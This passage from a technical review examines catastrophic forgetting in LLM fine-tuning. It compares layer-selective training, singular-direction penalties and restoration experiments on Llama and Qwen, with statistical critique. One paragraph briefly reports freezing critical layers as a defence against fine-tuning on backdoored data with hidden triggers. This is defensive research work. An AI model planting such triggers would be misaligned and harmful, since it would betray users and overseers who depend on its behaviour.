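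The retention results are weaker. After training on commonsense questions, the older Llama-7B scored 28.3% on MMLU with L2-LoRA and 23.1% with LoRA, compared with 29.8% before training. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored only 4.8 points above that. The LoRA score again comes from another paper. In a second table, Zhang and colleagues report 25.7% for LoRA after training on the same data, which halves L2-LoRA's advantage. After two more rounds of training on other tasks, the scores were 23.6% and 23.3%, both below chance.

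Zhang and colleagues don't report a control that spreads the same total penalty evenly over all layers. Without it, L2-LoRA's gains could come from limiting the update, regardless of which layers are penalized most. Reversing the schedule, so that the late layers get the strong penalty, would be a stricter test of the proposed layer roles.

One experiment directly compared training equal numbers of early and late layers. With the rest of Llama2-7B frozen, it trained the first two, four or six layers on mathematics, then the last two, four or six. AddSub is a set of short addition and subtraction problems.

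| Layers trained | MMLU, first layers | MMLU, last layers | AddSub, first layers | AddSub, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.95 | 43.95 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 40.37 | 43.85 | 3.29 | 13.42 |
| 4 | 41.45 | 43.68 | 4.05 | 14.68 |
| 6 | 41.71 | 43.88 | 11.14 | 17.22 |

Training the last layers taught the model more than training the first layers did, and barely lowered its MMLU score. This is better evidence than the L2-LoRA scores that early and late layers differ, because the number of trained layers is the same. But training six early layers did less harm than training two, which doesn't fit the idea that each early layer holds a share of general knowledge. One possible reason is that two layers have to change more than six to reduce the loss by the same amount, and the larger change to each layer does the damage.

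The AddSub result may also be a poor measure of arithmetic ability. A model that solves 3% of such simple problems is probably giving its answers in the wrong form, and the last two layers could learn the expected form without learning to add. The test also leaves out the middle layers, so it can't show whether Zhao and colleagues were right to prefer them.

### Training or freezing critical layers

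Liu and colleagues identified critical layers by how quickly the vectors change around them before fine-tuning. Training only these layers reduced the loss faster and further than training non-critical ones. This supports using their method to choose which layers to train, at least when judged by loss.

They also froze the critical layers while fine-tuning on backdoored data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. Freezing cut the success rate of these attacks by up to 40%. This is consistent with the first result, since layers that learn a wanted task easily should also learn an unwanted one easily. Neither experiment measured how much general ability the model keeps. Freezing is a useful defence only if the model still learns the legitimate task, because a model that learns less of everything also learns less of the backdoor.

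### Spreading the change over all layers

Spreading weight changes across many layers may matter more than choosing the right layers. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues trained a small share of each model's feed-forward weights, and compared selecting the same number of weights from every layer with selecting them regardless of layer.

They first estimated how much each row of the down-projection matrices contributes to a model's answers on MMLU by scaling the row's output from zero up to its actual value and averaging the gradient along the way. As a check, they set 1% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero. Removing the highest-scoring rows lowered performance on six general benchmarks by 37% on average, while removing the lowest-scoring rows lowered it by 11%. The scores therefore carry some information about which rows matter, although even the lowest-scoring rows contributed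 to performance.

LoKI trains the lowest-scoring rows in each layer and freezes everything else. For each run in the comparison, Wang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to rate how relevant a text is to a search query by training 10% of the rows.

| Rows trained | Average relative decline on six general benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring rows, equal quota per layer | 8.9% |
| Lowest-scoring rows in the whole model | 30.5% |
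| Highest-scoring rows in the whole model | 39.0% |

Dropping the equal quota more than tripled forgetting, while switching from the least to the most important rows increased it by less than nine points. The highest- and lowest-scoring rows tend to lie in the same layers, so selecting either group across the whole model concentrates most of the change in a few layers. This fits the early-layer results in Llama2-7B, where training two layers did more harm than training six.

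The experiment didn't include a test of random rows with an equal quota, so it doesn't show how much the importance scores help once the change is spread evenly. In Billa's experiments with BERT, randomly chosen layers even did better than the layers that had changed most.

The different quotas are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues also changed the learning rate. When they trained 30% of the rows, the average decline was only 0.5%, but the learning rate was 0.4 times the one they used for 10%. They suggest that the lower rate explains why training more weights led to less forgetting. A change in learning rate can therefore shift the result by several points, as much as many of the differences that other researchers attribute to the choice of layers.

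The 0.5% average also obscures a drop on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the model's score fell from 24.4 to 20.1 (18% in relative terms). A 24% gain on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense, offset this drop.

### Protecting directions instead of layers

Another approach treats all layers alike and protects certain directions within each matrix. Jin and colleagues tried this in the card game. For each selected matrix, they take the singular vectors with the k largest singular values, U_k and V_k, and remove from the gradient G everything that involves those directions:

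$$\tilde{G} = (I - U_k U_k^{\top})\, G\, (I - V_k V_k^{\top}), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \tilde{G}$$

where η is the step size. If v is one of the protected input directions, the right-hand bracket sends it to zero, so the update has no effect on it and Wv stays the same. The left-hand bracket does the same for the protected output directions. With plain gradient steps, the protected singular vectors and their singular values therefore stay exactly as they were, while the rest of the matrix can change.

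The table gives part of the result. Jin and colleagues don't say which model they used.

| Checkpoint | OOD, ordinary SFT | OOD, protected SFT | ID, ordinary SFT | ID, protected SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.24 | 15.38 | 24.79 | 21.79 |
| 300 | 16.24 | 17.09 | 37.18 | 34.19 |
| 600 | 11.54 | 13.25 | 50.00 | 47.86 |
| 800 | 5.98 | 11.54 | 64.00 | 66.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.98 | 8.97 | 66.67 | 70.35 |
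| 1,100 | 6.92 | 6.41 | 68.38 | 72.65 |
| 1,200 | 4.70 | 7.69 | 76.07 | 75.68 |

At checkpoint 800, the protected model solved 27 of 234 out-of-distribution hands and the ordinary model solved 14. That difference is about two standard errors, but it is the protected model's largest lead in 12 comparisons. Over the last five checkpoints, the protected model solved an average of 20 hands and the ordinary model 13. The protected model did better at nine of the 12 checkpoints, but they all come from the same pair of training runs, so they aren't independent.

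Slower learning could explain some of the early difference, since the protected model had lower ID accuracy up to checkpoint 600, but it doesn't explain the later difference. When both models had about 76% ID accuracy, the protected model still solved 18 OOD hands, while the ordinary one solved 11.

The protected model still fell from 17.09% to 7.69%, so most of the forgetting must have come through directions that the method left free. In the ordinary run, the space spanned by the strongest 256 input directions turned by only 0.84 degrees, so there was also little rotation to prevent. Protection reduced it to zero. Jin, Lv and colleagues had earlier reported rotations of 25 to 30 degrees for the leading vectors, perhaps because they used a different model or matrix. Jin and colleagues call protected SFT preliminary, which seems right.

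### A softer penalty with no map of layers

Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning (RPSFT), which Jin and colleagues developed later, replaces the hard projection with a penalty. It measures how far each selected matrix has moved from its starting weights W₀ within a block of leading directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{matrices}} \left\lVert U_k^{\top} (W - W_0)\, V_k \right\rVert_F^2$$

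The default settings are k = 768 and λ = 1. To see what this leaves free, write the whole change in the starting matrix's own directions and cut the result after row k and column k:

$$U^{\top}(W - W_0)V = \begin{pmatrix} C_{11} & C_{12} \\ C_{21} & C_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

RPSFT penalises only C₁₁, which is 3.5% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. At the same k, protected SFT would hold C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₁ at zero, which together make up 34% of the entries.

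Despite its name, RPSFT permits some rotation of the leading directions because it does not penalize C₁₂ and C₂₁, the blocks that determine how those directions mix with weaker ones. The block C₁₁ contains changes in the leading singular values and rotations among the leading directions. Jin and colleagues found less rotation than after ordinary SFT, but their plots by rank cover at most the first 512 vectors, so they include many rotations within the protected 768.

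They chose k from the gradients in the first attention layer, where the leading block made up roughly 5% of the matrix but contained about 20% of the gradient's squared norm. They took this as a sign that changes to the block strongly affect the loss, and used the same k everywhere.

Three instruction-tuned models were trained on OpenR1-Math, a set of worked mathematics problems. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the average over six mathematics tests, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the average over six tests of other abilities, with several attempts at each question.

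| Model | ID, SFT | ID, RPSFT | OOD, SFT | OOD, RPSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.70 | 26.01 | 43.31 | 43.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.81 | 39.20 | 52.66 | 53.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.65 | 26.86 | 41.12 | 42.76 |

RPSFT did better on both measures in all three models, but took 6% more computing time. The gains are small, though. For Llama, the out-of-distribution gain was 0.09 points when Jin and colleagues used four attempts per question, down from 3.64 points in an earlier, less careful evaluation with one attempt.

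Ranking methods by OOD accuracy alone would be misleading. On the two Qwen models, dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, kept slightly more OOD accuracy than RPSFT. But it left the models worse at mathematics than before training, so it preserved OOD accuracy partly because the models learned little from it.

The same problem affects the test of different values of k. When k covers the whole matrix, RPSFT becomes a penalty on the total distance from the starting weights, regardless of direction. The OOD figures below come from the noisier single-attempt evaluation.

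| Protected directions | Llama ID | Llama OOD | Qwen 7B ID | Qwen 7B OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 25.69 | 41.55 | 37.81 | 51.11 |
| 256 | 26.02 | 44.17 | 38.63 | 52.92 |
| 768 | 26.01 | 45.19 | 39.20 | 53.15 |
| 2,048 | 23.97 | 42.99 | 38.39 | 54.57 |
| All | 18.24 | 41.10 | 37.13 | 55.21 |
| Model before training | 17.64 | 40.58 | 36.53 | 55.26 |

With every direction protected, both models end up close to where they started. Since λ stays at 1, a larger k also means a stronger total penalty, so the table doesn't separate the effect of which directions are protected from the effect of how far the model may move. Penalising 768 random directions, or the total distance with a smaller λ, would help separate them. If these penalties worked just as well, the leading singular vectors would have no special role.

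Jin and colleagues penalise every selected layer equally, so the gains they report don't depend on knowing which layers carry which capabilities. They suggest that concentrating the penalty on early attention layers might reduce the overhead, but leave this for future work.

### Where to train and where the task is stored

Zhao and colleagues got their best result in the 7-billion-parameter model by training only the layers between 20% and 40% of the depth. L2-LoRA applies its strongest penalty to the first third of the layers, which covers most of that range. Yet both methods beat ordinary LoRA on GSM8K. The models differ, so both choices of layers could be right, but a simpler explanation is that ordinary LoRA changed the models too much in these experiments and that several ways of limiting the changes help. The uniform penalty in RPSFT and the lower learning rates in LoKI also fit this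 explanation.

Even if training only certain layers works best in a carefully controlled comparison, that wouldn't show that ordinary fine-tuning stores the task in those layers. Suppose a new skill has strength a + 3b, where a and b are the changes in two layers, and needs a strength of 1. Changing the second layer also damages an old ability, while changing the first doesn't. Gradient descent moves b three times as fast as a, so ordinary training ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The second layer then supplies 90% of the skill, and restoring its original weights would remove nearly all of what the model learned. But training only the first layer reaches a = 1, which gives the full skill with no damage, even though that layer supplied only 10% of the skill after ordinary training.

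Real models can also learn in layers they wouldn't normally use, as OLMo-7B did when Feng and colleagues froze all but its last eight layers. Selective training shows where a model can learn a task, while restoration tests where an earlier training run put it.

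## Why Llama and Qwen models respond differently

In the card-game experiment, restoring layers changed Llama's OOD accuracy but barely changed Qwen's. Jin and colleagues conclude that Qwen is more robust. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen model had lost little OOD accuracy, so restoration had little to recover. The two models also differed in training length, initial ability and number of layers. In a later study that trained other Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, the average OOD score rose for Llama and fell for Qwen.

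### The case for a more robust Qwen

The layer sweep did affect the Qwen model, even though its OOD accuracy stayed about the same. When Jin and colleagues restored the first 15 of its 28 layers, ID accuracy fell significantly, so the hybrids had lost part of the new skill.

Qwen's OOD accuracy also fell less than Llama's when Jin, Lv and colleagues replaced the RL-trained models' singular vectors with those from the end of SFT. They suggest that RL may have changed the directions of Qwen's singular vectors less.

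However, replacing all the singular vectors nearly turns a model back into its SFT version, which had an OOD accuracy of 8.97% in Llama and 17.09% in Qwen. Even if the procedure worked equally well in both models, we would expect accuracy to fall by about 7 points in Llama and less than 3 in Qwen. The actual falls were 5.6 and 0.8 points, or about 13 and 2 hands. The 4.8-point difference is only about one standard error if we treat the results as independent samples of 234 hands.

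Jin and colleagues also report that the internal activations shifted less in Qwen than in Llama during fine-tuning. These shifts are hard to compare between models because they depend on the scale of each model's vectors. A shift of 5 is large if the vectors for different prompts usually lie 10 apart, and small if they lie 100 apart. Dividing each shift by the typical distance between these vectors would make the comparison fairer. The plots also show only the two directions in which the activations vary most, so shifts in other directions can be missed.

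### How little Qwen had to recover

Qwen dropped from 46 solved OOD hands to 40, a difference of about 0.7 standard errors, compared with 2.7 for Llama's drop from 41 to 21. Even a perfect restoration would have recovered only six hands for Qwen, so we would expect a nearly flat curve whether or not particular layers had caused the loss.

The contrast between the two falls is itself uncertain. Using the standard errors of both falls, it comes to

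$$z = \frac{(0.1752 - 0.0897) - (0.1966 - 0.1709)}{\sqrt{0.0313^2 + 0.0358^2}} \approx \frac{0.060}{0.048} \approx 1.3$$

Only one model's fall is statistically clear, which doesn't establish that the models differ. Hand-by-hand results would allow a more precise comparison.

In a separate sweep, Jin and colleagues tested Qwen at 16 checkpoints, applying an RL method called GRPO to each. The table shows six of these checkpoints, with the number of solved hands in brackets.

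| Qwen checkpoint | ID accuracy after SFT | OOD accuracy after SFT | OOD accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09% | 19.67% (46) | 16.67% (39) |
| 400 | 32.48% | 15.38% (36) | 16.67% (39) |
| 800 | 46.58% | 14.10% (33) | 19.67% (46) |
| 1,000 | 49.57% | 13.68% (32) | 16.67% (39) |
| 1,300 | 60.70% | 17.95% (42) | 8.55% (20) |
| 1,600 | 67.52% | 12.82% (30) | 9.83% (23) |

The layer experiment treated checkpoint 800 as the end of Qwen's SFT. OOD accuracy at that checkpoint is 14.10% in the sweep and 17.09% in the main results. This difference of seven hands is larger than the six-hand loss that restoration was supposed to explain, and it may come from a different training run or from chance in the evaluation. In the sweep, Qwen loses 13 hands by checkpoint 800, or 1.6 standard errors.

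Qwen lost much more than this on the same game when RL from checkpoint 1,300 cut the number of OOD hands it got right from 42 to 20, about as large a fall as Llama's during SFT. Because this is the largest fall in the sweep, it is probably exaggerated by chance, but at three standard errors it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Restoring that RL model's layers to their checkpoint 1,300 weights would test Qwen better, because there would be about 22 hands to recover.

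### Losses on other benchmarks

Scores on unrelated tests give better evidence that Llama forgot more during card-game training. Jin and colleagues ran both models on five benchmarks at the best OOD checkpoint and at the end of SFT:

| Benchmark | Llama, best OOD checkpoint | Llama, end of SFT | Qwen, best OOD checkpoint | Qwen, end of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80 | 70 | 92 | 88 |
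| CommonsenseQA | 81 | 62 | 79 | 73 |
| GPQA | 44 | 32 | 44 | 42 |
| IFEval | 27 | 27 | 63 | 67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46 | 36 | 73 | 66 |
| Average | 55.6 | 45.4 | 70.2 | 67.2 |

Llama and Qwen started with almost the same scores on CommonsenseQA and GPQA, but Llama lost 19 points on CommonsenseQA and 12 on GPQA, while Qwen lost 6 and 2. Lower starting scores therefore can't explain Qwen's smaller losses on these tests.

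Every score is a whole number, which suggests that each benchmark had 100 questions. If so, Llama's average fall of 10.2 points is about 3.5 standard errors, and Qwen's fall of 3 points is about 1.1. The difference between the two falls is about 1.8 standard errors. The Llama model probably forgot more, but the cause could be either the model family or the training.

### The reversal after mathematics training

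Jin, Ni and colleagues later trained three instruction-tuned models on OpenR1-Math, the set of worked mathematics problems they used to test RPSFT. The pattern reversed with ordinary SFT. They gave each model four attempts at every OOD question and reported the share of attempts that were correct and the share of questions answered correctly at least once, both averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Attempts correct, before | Attempts correct, after | Questions solved at least once, before | Questions solved at least once, after |
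|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.57 | 43.31 | 63.87 | 61.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.08 | 52.66 | 71.66 | 72.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 47.32 | 41.12 | 64.74 | 65.31 |

By the first measure, Llama improved and both Qwen models got worse. By the second, all three moved the other way. This can happen if training changes how consistently a model answers. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts is

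$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

If a model always answers one of two questions correctly and never the other, its share of correct attempts is 50%, and so is its average chance of solving a question at least once in four attempts. If training changes the probability of a correct answer to 0.4 for both questions, the share of correct attempts falls to 40%, but the chance of solving each question at least once rises to 87%. The Qwen models may have become less consistent without losing the ability to find the answers.

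However, guessing also raises scores on the second measure. On GPQA, which has four options per question, independent random guesses would include the right answer 68% of the time. Before training, the three models scored between 54% and 61% on this measure. The share of correct attempts is therefore the better measure for multiple-choice tests.

Most of the contrast between the two larger models comes from one benchmark:

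| Change in share of attempts correct | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | +5.1 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| IFEval | +0.3 | −9.8 | −10.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | +5.4 | +2.1 | −9.7 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | +4.5 | +2.8 | −1.6 |
| Safety | −1.6 | −2.7 | −5.9 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −3.9 | −10.5 |

Llama 8B and Qwen 7B moved in the same direction on every benchmark except IFEval. Without IFEval, the average would have risen by 2.0 points in Llama and by 0.2 in Qwen 7B. Llama's IFEval score may have had less room to fall, because it was only 32% before training, compared with 64% for Qwen 7B. A score of 32% is very low for a model that Meta trained to follow instructions, so a problem with the prompt format or the scoring may have lowered it.

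The rise in Llama's out-of-distribution average is also uncertain. Half of it comes from MMLU-Pro, where the scores are consistent with a sample of 70 questions attempted four times each. With a sample that size, Llama's gain is only 15 more correct answers out of 280 attempts.

Qwen 3B lost 6.2 points and Qwen 7B lost 1.4, although they belong to the same family and were trained on the same data. This gap is larger than the one between Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, so size or the starting model's abilities may matter more than family.

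Llama also had more to learn from this dataset. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.64 to 25.70, while Qwen 7B's rose only from 36.53 to 37.81 and Qwen 3B's fell from 26.65 to 25.65. Training in mathematical reasoning may have helped Llama with the hard science questions in the OOD tests. Qwen's higher starting scores suggest that it had already received more of this training, though they don't show whether that happened during pre-training or later instruction tuning.

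Qwen also lost more than Llama when trained with LoRA. In an evaluation with one attempt per question, LoRA lowered Qwen 7B's average OOD score from 55.26 to 48.64, while Llama's rose slightly from 40.58 to 41.11. Neither model learned much mathematics from LoRA training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* also reports that SFT on a science task disrupted existing circuits (groups of connected components that together perform a function) in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more than RL did.

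### Do the same weight changes help both kinds of task?

Jin, Ni and colleagues explain the reversal by asking whether the weight changes that help with mathematics also help with the OOD tasks. For a small change Δw to the weights w, the loss on any task is approximately

$$\ell(w + \Delta w) \approx \ell(w) + \langle \nabla \ell(w), \Delta w \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta w^{\top} \nabla^2 \ell(w)\, \Delta w$$

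The second term on the right is negative if the change moves the model down the slope of that task's loss. The third term depends on curvature and grows with the square of the change. If the model is already near its best on a task, the slope is almost zero and the third term mostly determines the result, so most changes increase the loss.

The researchers computed the slope term for each layer. They describe it as mostly positive in Llama on both mathematics and OOD data, but weaker in Qwen on OOD data, where it changes sign between layers. They conclude that Llama's mathematics training also helped with other tasks, while Qwen was more exposed to harm from curvature.

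But the appendix defines the signal so that a positive value means the change raises the loss. By that definition, training would have made Llama worse at mathematics, which contradicts its scores. The plot probably uses the opposite sign, which would make the explanation consistent, but the paper doesn't resolve the conflict.

If Qwen's updates help in some layers and harm in others, their effects could partly cancel when an experimenter restores many layers together. This could also produce a flat restoration curve in the card game. However, the layer signals come from mathematics training, so testing this explanation would require measuring them on the card-game models.

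### Unequal amounts of training

The card-game experiment compared the models at very different stages of learning. At the end of SFT, Llama's in-distribution accuracy was nearly 80%, while Qwen's was about 47% in the separate sweep. Restoration also undid more training in Llama, which had 960 checkpoints after its reference, compared with Qwen's 680.

Training the same model for longer can make it forget much more. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Open-R1 data, its IFEval score fell from 54.2 to 51.8 by checkpoint 200, 47.3 by checkpoint 600 and 39.4 by checkpoint 2,400. The same model could therefore look robust or fragile depending on when training stopped. Training length alone doesn't explain forgetting, since Llama's out-of-distribution (OOD) average rose after 20 passes through OpenR1-Math, while the Qwen models trained for only 12.

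*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports independent card-game results for a Llama and a Qwen model. Some runs use an L2 penalty, which presumably limits how far the weights move from their starting values. Judging by their names, the "All-7" test counts all face cards as 7, and the "Regular" test counts them as 11, 12 and 13. The figures are percentage success rates.

| L2 penalty | Llama, ID | Llama, All-7 | Llama, Regular | Qwen, ID | Qwen, All-7 | Qwen, Regular |
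|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 56 | 25 | 4 | 42 | 22 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 21 | 8 | 24 | 13 | 10 |

With ordinary SFT, Qwen did better under the changed rules, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment. But with the smallest penalty, Llama solved as many All-7 hands as Qwen and had higher ID accuracy. This is good evidence that much of the contrast depends on how SFT changes the weights, and that Llama doesn't inevitably fail when the rules change. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities didn't have the same effect. At the two lower strengths of this penalty, Llama's ID accuracy stayed near 65%, but it solved at most 1% of the All-7 and Regular hands.

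### Differences in the models and the procedure

Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, while the Llama vision model has 40, of which probably only 32 run on text. Each restoration step of five layers therefore covers 18% of Qwen's layers but 12.5% of Llama's. Qwen's sweep also has six hybrids to Llama's eight, so a large random swing is less likely to appear in Qwen's curve.

Unlike Llama, Qwen2.5 also adds trainable bias vectors to the queries, keys and values in attention. Jin and colleagues list only weight matrices in their singular-vector analysis, so the fine-tuned biases may have stayed in place throughout the Qwen sweep.

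The starting models may also have differed in how well they followed instructions, which could affect OOD results because the OOD card game states its new rule in the prompt. Qwen scored 63% on IFEval at its best OOD checkpoint, while Llama scored 27%. A model that follows instructions well may be more likely to keep counting a king as 13 after training on examples where it counts as 10. Llama's low score could again come from the evaluation, so testing this explanation requires separately measuring how often each model writes the right number for a face card.

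The card-game experiments started from base models and the mathematics experiments from instruction-tuned ones, so the dataset may not be the only cause of the reversal. An instruction-tuned model has learned a style of answering that further SFT can disrupt. Training base and instruction-tuned versions of both families on each dataset would separate the effect of the dataset from that of the starting model.

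### Do the families work differently inside?

Some evidence suggests that Llama and Qwen models use their layers differently even before fine-tuning. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their main comparison used 100 facts that the models completed correctly and focused on the last token of each subject, such as "Needle" in "The Space Needle".

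In the GPT and Llama models, copying clean feed-forward outputs from early layers into the noised run had a large effect. In the Qwen models, copying early attention outputs also had a large effect, often concentrated in one layer. Choe and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more to factual recall in Qwen than in Llama.

Another of their tests gave a different result. They copied in a clean vector but held either attention or the feed-forward step at its noised output in the layers with the most concentrated effects. They then measured how much of the tracing effect disappeared:

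| Model | Attention held at its noised output | Feed-forward step held at its noised output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |

The two families hardly differ by this measure. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention's role, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. So in a third test, they set the attention or feed-forward updates of five neighbouring layers to zero at the subject's last token. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were related to the subject.

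Removing early attention reduced this number substantially in most Qwen models, and removing early feed-forward updates did so in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. But the difference between the families wasn't consistent, because Llama 3.2 3B behaved like a Qwen model, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples gave inconsistent results.

A large effect from early attention also doesn't show that the facts are stored there. When a name spans several tokens, the model has to combine them before it can look up a fact about the name, and attention moves information between tokens. A model family that splits names differently could depend more on early attention even if it stored facts in the same place. Choe and colleagues raise tokenisation and architecture as possible causes but don't settle the question.

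In the tracing test, the models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning examples mostly kept the pattern of the Llama or Qwen model they came from. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports similar stability for mathematics. The researchers removed the output of individual layers in base, instruction-tuned, distilled and RL-trained versions of Llama and Qwen models. The two families depended on their layers in different ways, but the layers that mattered most in a base model also mattered most in its later versions.

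This stability makes a lasting difference between families plausible, but it doesn't explain the restoration results. Removing a layer's output takes away everything the layer does, including what it learned in pre-training, whereas restoration undoes only the change from fine-tuning. A layer can therefore be essential to mathematics even if SFT added nothing new to it.

The weight changes that He and Cao measured didn't differ by model family either. The newer Qwen3 8B did respond when Jiang and colleagues restored its first nine layers in their text-revision experiment.

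### A matched experiment

A better comparison would use the text-only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in its base and instruction-tuned versions. The experimenter would train all four on the card game with several random seeds and tune the learning rate for each model. Training would stop when the models reached the same ID accuracy or, in a second comparison, when they had lost the same number of OOD hands.

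The experimenter could then restore each quarter of the layers separately, eight at a time in Llama and seven in Qwen. Each restoration should cover every weight in those layers, including the biases and the attention output matrix. Someone other than the experimenter should choose the reference checkpoint.

Adding Qwen2.5-Math would help test the role of mathematics. He and Cao point out that the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math have the same architecture but different pre-training data. If these two models responded differently to restoration, architecture couldn't be the reason.

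| Possible cause of the contrast | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Qwen had little to recover | Qwen's accuracy recovers like Llama's once both have lost the same number of hands |
| Llama had learned more of the task | The contrast shrinks when ID accuracy is equal |
| Qwen started out better at following instructions | The contrast shrinks between instruction-tuned versions with similar scores |
| Qwen had seen more mathematics | Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math respond differently |
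| Architecture or another family difference | The contrast remains after all this matching |

The test also needs more hands. Comparing how much two models recover involves four accuracies, so if each is about 13%, the standard error for n independent hands is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.13 \times 0.87}{n}}$$

This is 4.4 percentage points for 234 hands, or about half of Llama's original loss. With 1,000 hands it falls to 2.1 points, and testing every hybrid on the same hands could reduce it further. The number of distinct hands is limited, because four cards from 13 ranks give only 1,820 combinations, some of which can't make 24. Repeated attempts at each hand would reduce evaluation noise, and more training runs would show how much the results depend on the seed.

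If a difference remained, it could still come from either architecture or pre-training data, since Llama and Qwen differ in both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to pre-train both architectures on the same data, which would take the least compute with small models.
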